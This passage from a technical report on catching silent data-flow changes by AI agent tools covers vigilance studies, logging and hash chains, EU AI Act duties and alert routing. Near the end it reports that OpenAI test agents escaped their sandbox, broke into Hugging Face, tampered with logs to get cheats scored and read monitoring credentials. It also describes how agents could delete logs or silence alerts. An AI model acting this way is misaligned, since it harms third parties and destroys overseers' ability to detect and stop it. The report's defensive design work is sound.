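That comparison is fragile because the first figure comes from twelve people and the second from six. One more success in the smaller group would have doubled its rate to 18%, and even if every task were independent, a 95% interval for 1 of 11 would run from almost zero to about 41%. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and it remained after adjusting for task difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues call the difference suggestive.

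Fading caution alone also doesn't explain the figures. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round resolved about 39% of the silent defects. If a failure made people more careful and the effect then wore off, their rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. Those six people, or the defects they received, may have been unusual. When the researchers combined both groups, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure.

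Performance improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. Afterwards they were no more likely to make additional checks, but more of them recognised the defect. Practice could account for some of the improvement. Participants' confidence hardly changed, even though the results had shown many of them that it was misplaced.

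The 61% miss rate may understate how often operators would miss silent changes in data flows. One task in three contained a silent defect, far more than an operator would meet in practice, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that people would miss a larger share of defects if they were rarer. But some participants said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more carefully if the stakes were higher. The tasks were also short and artificial, so the result could be quite different in a large project that the developer knows well.

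### How developers say they oversee agents

Interviews suggest that developers take similar shortcuts at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (June 2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents. The developers described overseeing an agent mostly before and after its work, by restricting what it could do, planning tasks with it and reviewing the results. They rarely watched it while it was running, and when they did, they usually skimmed its log. Some looked for trouble only when a run took unusually long.

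The researchers identified four shortcuts that developers used when they reviewed finished work. Each has an obvious weakness if the problem is a changed destination:

| Shortcut | How it could miss a changed destination |
|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | The plan was made before the tool added a recipient |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests check the result, which is still correct |
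| Skimming the output and summaries | The summary doesn't mention the new address |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer doesn't know which addresses a service normally uses |

One developer ran the same prompt through two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. For data flows, such agreement would offer little protection if both agents used the same altered tool. Others were much stricter, including one who read and approved every line of code for serious projects because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how it worked.

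Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can review everything that a fast agent produces. That fairly describes the developers' situation, but the interviews can't show which shortcuts are safe, because they relied on developers' own reports and didn't measure what the developers missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when participants gave agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to skip live monitoring. Agents that work for longer give developers more to watch and probably make continuous monitoring even less realistic.

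### Shorter watches and planted tests

The oldest remedy is to limit the length of a watch. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance. A telephone message in the middle of a watch, asking participants to do better, also restored their performance for a while. This suggests that exhaustion is not the only cause of the decline, since a phone call provides little rest.

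Sawyer and colleagues recommend 30-minute shifts for network monitoring because detection in their experiment held steady for three ten-minute periods and fell in the fourth, but they did not test such shifts. The shifts would work only if analysts recover between them, which depends on what they do in the meantime. Moving an analyst from one list of addresses to another might not help much. Switching to a different kind of work is closer to Mackworth's arrangement, but his participants rested, so his result doesn't show that a change of task is enough.

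If events arrive quickly, a larger team might help more than shorter shifts, since each person could review events at a slower pace. In the network task, doubling the speed of events lowered participants' performance by about 22 percentage points, twice the drop in the final ten minutes. Neither remedy makes much sense for ordinary users of an agent, because they aren't on watch, and a host that relies on them to act as if they were is poorly designed.

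Unlike shorter watches, planted tests make apparent threats more common. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds, or fails to, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. The airport learns how many planted threats each screener catches, and the screener gets feedback that real work seldom provides. Real bombs are so rare that an airport can't easily measure whether this practice helps people find them.

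Controlled experiments give some support. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to make people less ready to answer "no" when targets were rare. Several failed, but brief retraining periods worked. In these periods, targets were common and participants learned whether each answer was right. Participants then stayed less ready to answer "no" when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. This is more encouraging than the coding study, where people seemed to become less cautious after one correct task. However, participants saw many targets during retraining, whereas the coding agent failed visibly only once per round.

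Planted tests also have drawbacks. Sawyer and colleagues warn that artificial signals can increase false alarms. In Sawyer's earlier experiments, people were more accurate when targets were more common, but they found the work more demanding.

In the worked example, two of the 200 new destinations each day are wrong. If a person reviews all 200 without a detector, adding 20 harmless test destinations would raise the share that should be reported from 1% to 10%. Under Wolfe's miss rates, the reviewer would then miss 16% of the real wrong destinations instead of 30%, and would catch about two more a week for 10% more reviewing. This is only an illustration, because those miss rates come from looking for tools in pictures. If a detector has already reduced the list to four alerts a day, about half of them real, the target is no longer rare and planted tests would be useful mainly for measurement.

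A test has to resemble a real event, or operators will learn to recognise tests and treat everything else as harmless. For an email tool, the company could add a hidden recipient, at an address it controls, to an email containing a dummy invoice, and hold the message at the mail service. It should reveal the test as soon as the operator has answered, and tell those who missed it what they could have checked. The coding study suggests that this feedback matters, since most participants were already checking something and needed to know what to look for.

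The same tests would show how many harmful changes operators miss. Surveys of fatigue and counts of dismissed alerts can't measure this. Anthropic's experiment with altered permission prompts worked this way. Companies that use such tests should also count the mistakes operators make about harmless destinations.

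## Recording changes so that they can be found later

Even well-trained operators will miss some changes, and other changes never raise an alert. A log of dated entries lets a company find these changes later. If the company learns in December that an email tool has been copying messages to a stranger, it can look up the first and last affected emails, count those in between and tell the clients concerned. An alert can't do this, because it covers only what looked suspicious when the software checked.

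The company doesn't even need to know the stranger's address. Suppose one table, `requested`, lists every recipient in the host's tool calls, and another, `delivered`, lists every recipient in the mail service's log. This query finds each address that received email without a matching request:

```sql
SELECT d.recipient,
       MIN(d.time) AS first_seen,
       MAX(d.time) AS last_seen,
       COUNT(*)    AS emails
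FROM delivered AS d
LEFT JOIN requested AS r
  ON  r.message_id = d.message_id
  AND r.recipient  = d.recipient
WHERE r.recipient IS NULL
GROUP BY d.recipient;
```

For a user of postmark-mcp, the result would have included the address at giftshop.club, the date of the first copy and the number of copies. But somebody has to run the query. The address was already in users' mail logs, but nobody was alerted until Koi's report. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft international standard on AI logging, says more generally that a log's value depends partly on having processes or tools to act on it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, adds that most mid-sized companies have policies for keeping logs, but often can't show that anyone knows how to retrieve them.

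Running the query every night would let the log serve as an alarm, with a delay of up to a day. The log also has to go back far enough to show when a leak began. If the company deletes entries after 30 days, a leak that began in July will appear in December to have begun in November.

### What to record

The draft standard lists the usual parts of a log entry: a time, a source, a type of event, the content and a level of severity. Someone investigating a changed data flow also needs to know where the data was supposed to go, where it went and what the operator did about the change.

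OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common field names for recording what software does, so that one program can read another's records. The table compares the information needed here with OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, based on the version history in Greptime (2026), which covers versions up to 1.41.

| Information | In the OpenTelemetry conventions? |
|---|---|
| Time | Yes |
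| Agent and session | Yes |
| Tool and hash of its definition | Name and full definition, but no hash |
| Arguments, or a redacted digest | Full arguments, but no digest |
| Requested destination | Only as part of the arguments |
| Actual destination | No field for the final recipient |
| Intermediary | Partly, through general fields for network addresses |
| Person responsible | No field for who authorised the agent |
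| Approval | No |
| Alert shown | No |
| Operator's response | No |

The conventions suit a developer who wants to know why a task failed. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* notes that the conventions identify the software that ran, whereas an auditor would ask who authorised it, under what constraints, and whether those constraints held. A company can add its own fields to record this information, but other companies' tools won't recognise them.

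The comparison may also soon be out of date. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists their status as "Development", and the project has since moved them to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*. Names already differ between products. The official field for a tool's arguments is `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, but Axiom's *Manual instrumentation*, a guide from a company that stores logs, uses `gen_ai.tool.arguments`. A search for one name won't find records stored under the other, so an operator could mistake the empty result for a day without tool calls.

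The last two rows of the table matter because a log of the software alone can't show why nobody stopped a leak. The alert may never have appeared, the operator may have ignored it, or the operator may have read it and approved the transfer. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work because many failures come from unclear delegation or from how people exercise oversight.

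This invented record covers the email with invoice 2217 and its hidden recipient. The hashes are shortened.

```json
{
  "event": "df-0481",
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:07Z",
  "from_host": {
    "agent": "office-assistant 3.2",
    "session": "s-7731",
    "responsible_person": "user-118",
    "tool": "send_email",
    "definition_hash": "9c41...e07a",
    "definition_approval": "admin-2, 2026-08-12",
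    "arguments_digest": "51bd...c2f8",
    "data": "invoice 2217 (sensitive)",
    "requested_destination": ["accounts@client.example"],
    "intermediary": "gateway.company.example"
  },
  "from_mail_service": {
    "message_id": "m-20931",
    "actual_destination": [
      "accounts@client.example",
      "archive@mailstore.example"
    ],
    "approval_of_new_address": "none",
    "status": "on hold"
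  },
  "from_alert_service": {
    "alert": "hidden recipient, text version 4",
    "shown_to": "user-118",
    "shown_at": "2026-10-05T09:14:08Z",
    "response": "keep on hold and report",
    "responded_at": "2026-10-05T09:14:49Z"
  }
}
```

The definition's hash still matches the one the administrator approved, and the requested address is correct, so the problem is visible only in the two lists of destinations. The record contains "none" for the missing approval because an absent field could also mean that the software failed to record an approval. The operator responded 41 seconds after the alert, when the first part of the record already existed. The software should store the response as a new entry with the same event number and combine the entries for display, so that it never has to edit an old one.

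### Comparing independent records

An agent that can run shell commands can usually change any file that its user account can change, including a log on the same machine. It could delete the log because of planted instructions, or by mistake while freeing disk space. The host should therefore send each entry straight to another machine, using an account that can add entries but not change or delete them, and that the agent cannot access. CEN-CENELEC's international draft allows for this because it includes observers outside the AI system among the sources for a log.

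Moving the log elsewhere doesn't help if the program writing the entries leaves something out. The log that postmark-mcp wrote contained the requested recipient and nothing about the copy. To expose that, the company needs a second record from a system that the tool doesn't control. Three such records can reveal different kinds of leak:

| What happens to the invoice | Host's record | Mail service's record | Network record |
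|---|---|---|---|
| The tool adds a hidden recipient | One recipient | **Two recipients** | Usual connection to the mail service |
| The tool sends a second email | One tool call | **Two emails** | Usual connection to the mail service |
| The tool uploads the invoice to a stranger's server | One recipient | One recipient | **Connection to an unknown server** |
| Planted instructions make the agent choose a stranger's address | Stranger's address | Stranger's address | Usual connection to the mail service |

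In each of the first three rows, one record (in bold) doesn't match the others. In the fourth, all three match because the wrong address was already in the tool call. Comparing records can't detect that case, so the company has to rely on a rule about new destinations.

The query matches the records by message number, which the host gets from the tool's reply. A tool could return a false number, but the real email would then have no matching tool call, so the query would still list its recipients. When the tool server runs on somebody else's machine, the company can't record the server's connections and would miss the upload in the third row. The company can still get the mail service's log if it owns the mail account.

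Some mismatches are harmless. For example, a mail service may replace a mailing list's address with its members' addresses, or a company may automatically copy all outgoing email to an archive. The query needs a list of such exceptions, with exact addresses.

A record can also stop. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard on logging, defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that doesn't occur. A host could add an entry every hour, even when the agent is idle, so that a gap would show that logging had failed or somebody had turned it off.

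### Making later edits visible

Someone with full control of the machine that stores the log can still rewrite it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two texts end to end. The chain starts with a fixed value, h₀. To check an entry, software recomputes its hash from the stored text and previous hash, then compares the result with the hash in the log.

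Suppose a log has five entries and an attacker removes the hidden recipient from entry 3. A colleague outside the company has a copy of the original h₅.

| What the attacker changes | Check of entry 3 | Check of entry 4 | Check of entry 5 | h₅ in the log and outside copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of entry 3 | **Fails** | Passes | Passes | Same |
| Also h₃ | Passes | **Fails** | Passes | Same |
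| Also h₄ | Passes | Passes | **Fails** | Same |
| Also h₅ | Passes | Passes | Passes | **Different** |

Each repair moves the failure one entry further along, because the next hash still covers the old value. Once the attacker has replaced all three hashes, the chain has no internal errors and only the outside copy reveals the change. A copy of h₂ would not reveal it, because h₂ doesn't cover entry 3. The attacker could also delete entries 4 and 5, leaving a valid chain of three, and only the outside copy would show that entries were missing.

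The company can send the latest hash to an auditor or to a storage service with a separate administrator. If it does this every hour, an attacker can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without detection. The company can't recover altered entries from a hash, so it also needs an outside copy of the log if it wants to restore them.

A hash chain also can't ensure that its entries are accurate. If postmark-mcp had kept its own log in a hash chain, the log would have left out the hidden recipient and still passed every check.

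Transparency logs apply the idea to records that anyone can inspect. The best-known ones list certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Such a log combines hashes in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one hash is left. The log's operator then needs only 20 hashes to prove that a certificate is among a million others. Observers can also check that each new version of the log extends the old one, and they can compare the versions they received to see whether the operator has shown them different ones.

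A public list still helps only if someone reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when other people pointed them out, and acknowledged that its own monitoring should have caught them earlier.

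A registry of tool servers could publish the hash of every tool definition and code release in a log in the same way. If the host refused any version missing from the log, a dishonest publisher could not give one customer a special version without leaving a public trace. The log would have done little against postmark-mcp, whose publisher released the malicious version to everyone, because it would have contained an accurate hash of the malicious code.

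### When the log contains the data at risk

The arguments of an email tool include the email. A log that stores those arguments in full therefore contains a second copy of every emailed invoice, which anyone with access to the log can read. If an outside company runs the logging service, that company also receives the data.

Storing a digest of the arguments avoids this. An investigator who has a copy of invoice 2217 can compute its digest and check whether that document was the one that was sent. The method works only for exact copies, and an ordinary hash doesn't always hide the content. A ten-digit account number has only ten billion possible values, so a computer that tries a billion hashes a second would find the right one within ten seconds. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret, prevents this as long as the secret isn't stored with the log.

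Destinations have to stay readable and searchable for investigators. They can be personal data too, so the company should restrict who can look them up. If it also needs the full arguments for a while, it can encrypt them in a separate store and delete them after, say, 30 days. The hash chain would cover only their digest, so deleting the arguments wouldn't break it.

Storage is another reason to record less. At a million tool calls a day, as in the worked example, one-kilobyte records would take up about a gigabyte a day, or roughly 180 gigabytes in six months. Full conversations take much more space because OpenTelemetry's field for input messages contains the entire history, which the host resends at every turn. If a session has 50 turns and each adds a message of the same length, logging the field at every turn stores 1,275 messages instead of 50. An earlier version of the conventions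 recorded each message as a separate event, but according to Greptime, these events flooded long conversations and were painful to search.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for logging and human oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists areas such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement, and Annex I covers products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An agent that only sends invoices would normally fall outside both, while one that screens job applicants would fall under Annex III. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, so a company can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents.

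In the act, a system's provider develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it.

| Article | Who has to act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
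| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

Logs must be kept for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose, though other laws, particularly those on personal data, can change that period. Both duties cover only logs "under their control", as datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* explains, so neither company has to obtain the records of a mail service or router that somebody else runs, even though those are often the records that would expose a hidden recipient.

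Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs of events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, to monitor an AI system after its sale, and to let deployers monitor its operation. It doesn't mention destinations, tool definitions or intermediaries, though a changed tool might count as a substantial modification if it affected the system's compliance or intended purpose. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

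Article 14, in the European Commission's edition, covers several problems that the experiments on operators found. The people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and to bring the system to a safe halt. Article 26, in the same edition, requires that they have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system. None of these duties specifies an alert, so a provider could meet Article 12 with a log that no one reads until something goes wrong, although the deployer would still have to monitor the system.

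*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), from the European Parliament and Council, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. Both dates are fixed, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), and systems already in use by those dates are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that, for some Annex I products, the Commission may also limit Articles 12, 14 and 19, among others, where the product's own safety law gives equivalent protection. Machinery has separate rules.

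### Unfinished standards

Two standards are meant to explain how to meet Article 12. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), ISO/IEC 24970 provides the international technical specification for AI logging, and prEN 18229-1 connects it to the requirements of the act. Neither was finished in June 2026, when ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had just gone out for comment.

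The European draft would link how long logs are kept to the harm a system could cause. If the harm is irreversible, the provider would have to ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. This rule would suit data leaks, which companies often discover late and can rarely undo. But the draft defines harm as injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights, so a leak of medical records would be more likely to qualify than a leak of prices.

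CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, plan to publish prEN 18229-1 at the end of May 2027, about six months before the first deadline. If the responses to the draft are positive, they may skip the final vote to save time. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if they do, they will leave the comments for the next version.

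Companies that follow a published standard are presumed to comply with the AI Act only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The first AI Act standard to reach that stage covers quality management, not logging, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

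## Getting the alert to someone who can act

In the invented example of invoice 2217, the user who received the alert could keep the email on hold but couldn't disconnect the tool that had added the hidden recipient. They had to phone the security desk for that. The company could keep losing invoices until someone answered who had permission to switch the tool off.

To stop a leak, an alert has to be sent to the right person, arrive, get a response in time, lead to the right decision, and reach someone with the power to carry out that decision. If each of these five steps worked 95% of the time and they failed independently, only 77% of alerts (0.95⁵) would stop a leak, however good the detector was.

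### Who should receive what

Users, administrators and security teams know different things about a changed destination and can stop different things.

| | What they know | What the alert should contain | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Whether they meant to include this recipient | The old and new addresses, the document, and one question | This email |
| Administrator | Which tools and versions the company approved | The tool, its version, when it changed, and every machine that runs it | The tool, on all machines |
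| Security team | What else has happened on the network | The full record, earlier emails to the same address, and other affected users | Accounts, credentials and network connections |

The software should usually ask the user first. If they don't recognise the address, it should automatically alert the administrator and the security team, because a user who has pressed "Keep on hold" may consider the matter closed.

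One person also has to be responsible for the alert. If the same message goes to a user, an administrator and a shared mailbox, everyone who receives it may assume somebody else is dealing with it. For a freelancer, all three messages reach the same person, so the host needs a safe default for when that person is asleep.

### A separate channel

An alert about a changed gateway or email tool should not depend on that gateway or tool for delivery. If an intruder has taken over the recipient's mailbox, the intruder may answer questions sent there.

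Agents can also interfere with records and possibly with alerts. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Researchers from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the agents behaved (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs while trying to make the test's scoring software accept cheats. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents also read a store of 956 secrets that included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Someone who holds such credentials might be able to silence or falsify an alert, depending on what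 the credentials permit.

The software that sends alerts therefore needs to be as separate from the agent as the log is. High-priority alerts should also reach people by a second route, such as a phone call. A rarely used route can fail without anyone noticing, so the company should send a test message through it regularly and require an answer.

### Acknowledging, escalating and stopping

An acknowledgement should mean "I'm dealing with this", because it stops the software from contacting anyone else. If the person who acknowledged the alert then gets distracted, the alert is lost. To cover this case, a second timer can start at the acknowledgement and run until somebody records a decision.

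If nobody acknowledges the alert within a set time, it should go to the next person on a list. If each person answers in time with probability a, the chance that k people in a row all fail to answer is (1 − a)ᵏ. With a = 70%, the first person fails to answer 30% of the time, but the first three all fail only 2.7% of the time. The 2.7% is optimistic because a public holiday or a broken paging service affects everyone on the list. If each person has ten minutes to answer, the third answer may come half an hour after the alert. By the timing rule, that is fast enough for a tool that copies 30 emails a day but too slow for a two-second upload.

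Whoever answers needs permission to stop the flow without first finding a manager. They also need to know how sure they have to be. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, H the harm that a pause would prevent, and C the cost of pausing for nothing. Pausing is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

If an attack would do fifty times as much harm as a pause, the responder should pause whenever the probability of an attack is above about 2%. A responder who waits until an attack seems more likely than not is using a threshold of 50%.

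OpenAI changed its rules in this direction after the attack. It now aims to have its monitoring system notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software that would end a test if nobody responds.

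### Forwarding notices in Gmail and Microsoft 365

Email forwarding is an everyday example of a silent event. Once someone switches it on, copies of messages go to another address while the mailbox keeps working as before. Google and Microsoft both send alerts about forwarding, but to different people.

According to Google's *Automatically forward Gmail messages to another account*, Gmail shows the user a notice naming the new address for the first week after forwarding begins, and a similar notice for filters that forward only some messages. Users who didn't set up the forwarding should immediately change their password and then turn forwarding off. Changing the password first makes sense because an intruder who still has it could turn forwarding back on.

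A week-long notice is short enough to limit habituation, but an owner who is away for ten days could miss it. Google also sends a verification link to the new address before forwarding starts. This protects strangers from unwanted mail but does little for the mailbox's owner, because a thief forwarding mail to their own address would click the link. Administrators can remove the risk by switching off user forwarding for the whole organisation, but it is on by default, according to Google's *Let users automatically forward their own Gmail emails*.

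By default, Microsoft 365 alerts administrators when someone creates a forwarding rule. Microsoft rates this alert "Informational". It appears on a page that only people with certain roles can view, and Microsoft can also email it to a list of recipients. An administrator can assign the alert to somebody and mark it as in progress or resolved. A company still needs its own rule for handling alerts that stay at the initial status, "New".

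This alert covers only rules that people create in Outlook on the web or through PowerShell, a command-line tool. The page warns administrators of this, but someone who sees only the list of alerts could assume that no alert means no new rules. Administrators can also limit the number of emails about an alert per day, so an attacker could use up the limit by creating harmless rules first.

Microsoft issues a separate alert, rated "High", when someone automatically forwards email to a suspicious external account. In 2021 it raised this alert from "Medium" and lowered the one about new rules from "Low" to "Informational", so that the ratings would better reflect the risk. The change resembles ranking events by destination and leaving routine ones in the log. But Microsoft issues the high alert only if it finds the address suspicious, so a thief with a new and unremarkable mailbox might trigger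 only the informational one.

Neither company's documentation gives figures on how many people notice these alerts or how many thefts they stop, and there seems to be no independent measurement. The notices are useful as examples of designs in use, but they aren't proof that such alerts work.

A good design would alert both the mailbox's owner, who knows whether they set up the forwarding, and the administrator, who can check whether the same address appears in other mailboxes.

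### Subprocessor notices

Data can also start going to a new company when a supplier changes its own suppliers. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, a supplier that handles the data on its behalf is a processor, and the processor's own supplier is a subprocessor. Article 28 requires a processor with general permission to hire subprocessors to inform the controller of any intended change to them, so that the controller can object. This contractual notice alerts the controller to a new destination for the data.

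According to the law firm BCLP, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, considers that a processor must actively tell the controller about a new subprocessor, and that updating an online list the controller has to check is not enough. Microsoft publishes a list of its subprocessors and lets customers subscribe to changes. A customer who never subscribes would have to rely on other notices, much as a host must opt in to receive notices of changed tools under the Model Context Protocol.

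Anthropic became such a subprocessor for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, on 7 January 2026. Microsoft had offered Anthropic's models since September 2025 to customers who opted in under Anthropic's own terms, but from 7 January the models were available by default to most commercial customers. Microsoft had added a setting for administrators on 8 December, 30 days before the change. The setting was off by default in the EU, the UK and the countries of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), because Anthropic's processing fell outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in the region.

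Microsoft's notice to administrators, reprinted in itelio's *Anthropic models will be available by default in Copilot experiences*, covers most of what a data-flow alert needs. It names the new recipient, gives the dates, explains the exception to the EU Data Boundary and shows where to opt out. Users would also see a label when Copilot used an Anthropic model. But if administrators didn't read the notice, the setting stayed at its default, which was off in Europe and on outside the excluded regions. Microsoft's documentation doesn't give the share of customers in each group who changed the setting, which would be good evidence of how many administrators act on such notices.

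Microsoft later introduced a separate setting for Anthropic's models in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, which is on by default for European organisations that joined after 25 March 2026. Microsoft tells older customers to check their message centre for their default. For those whose default was on, processing outside the EU Data Boundary would begin on 4 May, according to the notice in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*. An administrator who noted in December that Anthropic was off might therefore have had an outdated record by May.

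In July, Microsoft enabled models that OpenAI operates itself (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Copilot had previously used OpenAI's models on Microsoft's infrastructure. It was unclear how the menu of models would distinguish the two, so a user could choose a familiar model without realising that a different company was running it.

Microsoft has also shortened its notice period for new AI subprocessors. It earlier promised at least six months' notice of any new subprocessor that would handle customer data. PPC Land (2026) quotes a contract dated 22 May 2026 that allows 30 days' notice for AI subprocessors if customers can disable them until at least six months after the notice. PPC Land concludes that customers then lose the right to disable them, but six months is a minimum, so Microsoft could keep the option available for longer.

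The Anthropic setting appeared 30 days before it took effect, but the contract didn't allow such a short notice period until over four months later. Microsoft may still have kept its earlier promise by giving formal notice before the setting appeared.

Thirty days is long by the timing rule, but the person who can judge a new subprocessor often can't switch it off. A privacy officer may understand the legal risk, but only a global administrator can enable Anthropic for a customer in a region where it is off. A customer who rejects a subprocessor may cancel the affected subscription without penalty. If the service is part of a suite, the customer must cancel the whole suite, so refusing one AI supplier could mean giving up the company's email. PPC Land cites the lawyer Oliver Schmidt-Prietz, who advises companies to settle in advance who monitors the notices, who decides, and whether the business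 can disable the feature.

### Equifax and Target

A notice can also go to people who no longer have the relevant job. In March 2017, staff at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, emailed colleagues about a serious flaw in widely used web software. The recipient list was out of date, so the people responsible for installing the fix did not get the message, according to the US Government Accountability Office's 2018 report on the breach. Attackers used the flaw to steal personal data on more than 145 million people over 76 days.

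Equifax had equipment that inspected encrypted network traffic, but a certificate the equipment needed had expired, so traffic kept flowing without inspection. When staff renewed the certificate on 29 July, they noticed suspicious traffic almost at once. The Accountability Office reports that the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach. A House of Representatives committee, in its 2018 report, puts the period without inspection at 19 months, which implies an earlier expiry. Nobody received an alert that inspection had stopped, even though a certificate's expiry date is known from the day it is issued.

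The retailer Target's detection system worked when attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the company in late 2013. It raised alerts on 30 November and 2 December, when the attackers installed software for sending the card data out, according to a 2014 report by staff of the US Senate's Commerce Committee. The system could have deleted the software automatically, but Target had not turned that feature on. Target later said that its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. The Justice Department contacted the company on 12 December, twelve days after the first of these alerts, and Target removed most of the malicious software three days later.

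The Senate staff's account of the alerts at Target relies heavily on press reports, and it doesn't show whether the team was careless or made an understandable mistake among many similar warnings. Target needed a better rule for when to stop and investigate, whereas at Equifax, a test of the inspection equipment would have revealed the problem.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI also had alerts before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its staff investigated them. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's report gives this sequence, with times in UTC:

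| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The report describes none |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert followed an outage, and staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
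| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | The report describes none |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face | The report describes none |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A third alert reported unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
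| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI informed Hugging Face |

Hugging Face heard from OpenAI about nine days after the agents first extracted confidential data from its systems, at 04:38 on 11 July. By then it had found the attack itself and replaced two of the stolen credentials. It had also reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's message identified the source but came too late to prevent the break-in.

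OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a possible victim. The two companies did not make the connection until three days later, when they compared credentials and Hugging Face reported that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the name or whether anyone at Hugging Face had recognised it. Companies that operate agents could avoid some of this delay by checking their own outgoing traffic whenever a service their agents might use reports an attack.

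The alert of 27 June reached people who could investigate, and they correctly linked the activity to the test and the message board. But they advised, two weeks before the break-in, that the test did not have to stop. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, though an internal team had seen some of that communication in May. On 5 July, staff responded much more forcefully, but they repaired the service and let the tests resume, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

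On 19 July, staff began stopping the tests five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 and created an administrator account at 16:48, which staff deleted about eight hours later. The agents also solved their assigned task three minutes before staff began to stop them. The alert came just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, and the two earlier alerts also came on a weekend. OpenAI doesn't say whether staffing affected the response.

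Under the new rule, staff who received a page at 12:03 and couldn't rule out a real problem would have had to pause by 12:33. If the page had arrived 30 minutes later, the deadline would have been 13:03. Both deadlines are well before the agents read the secrets.

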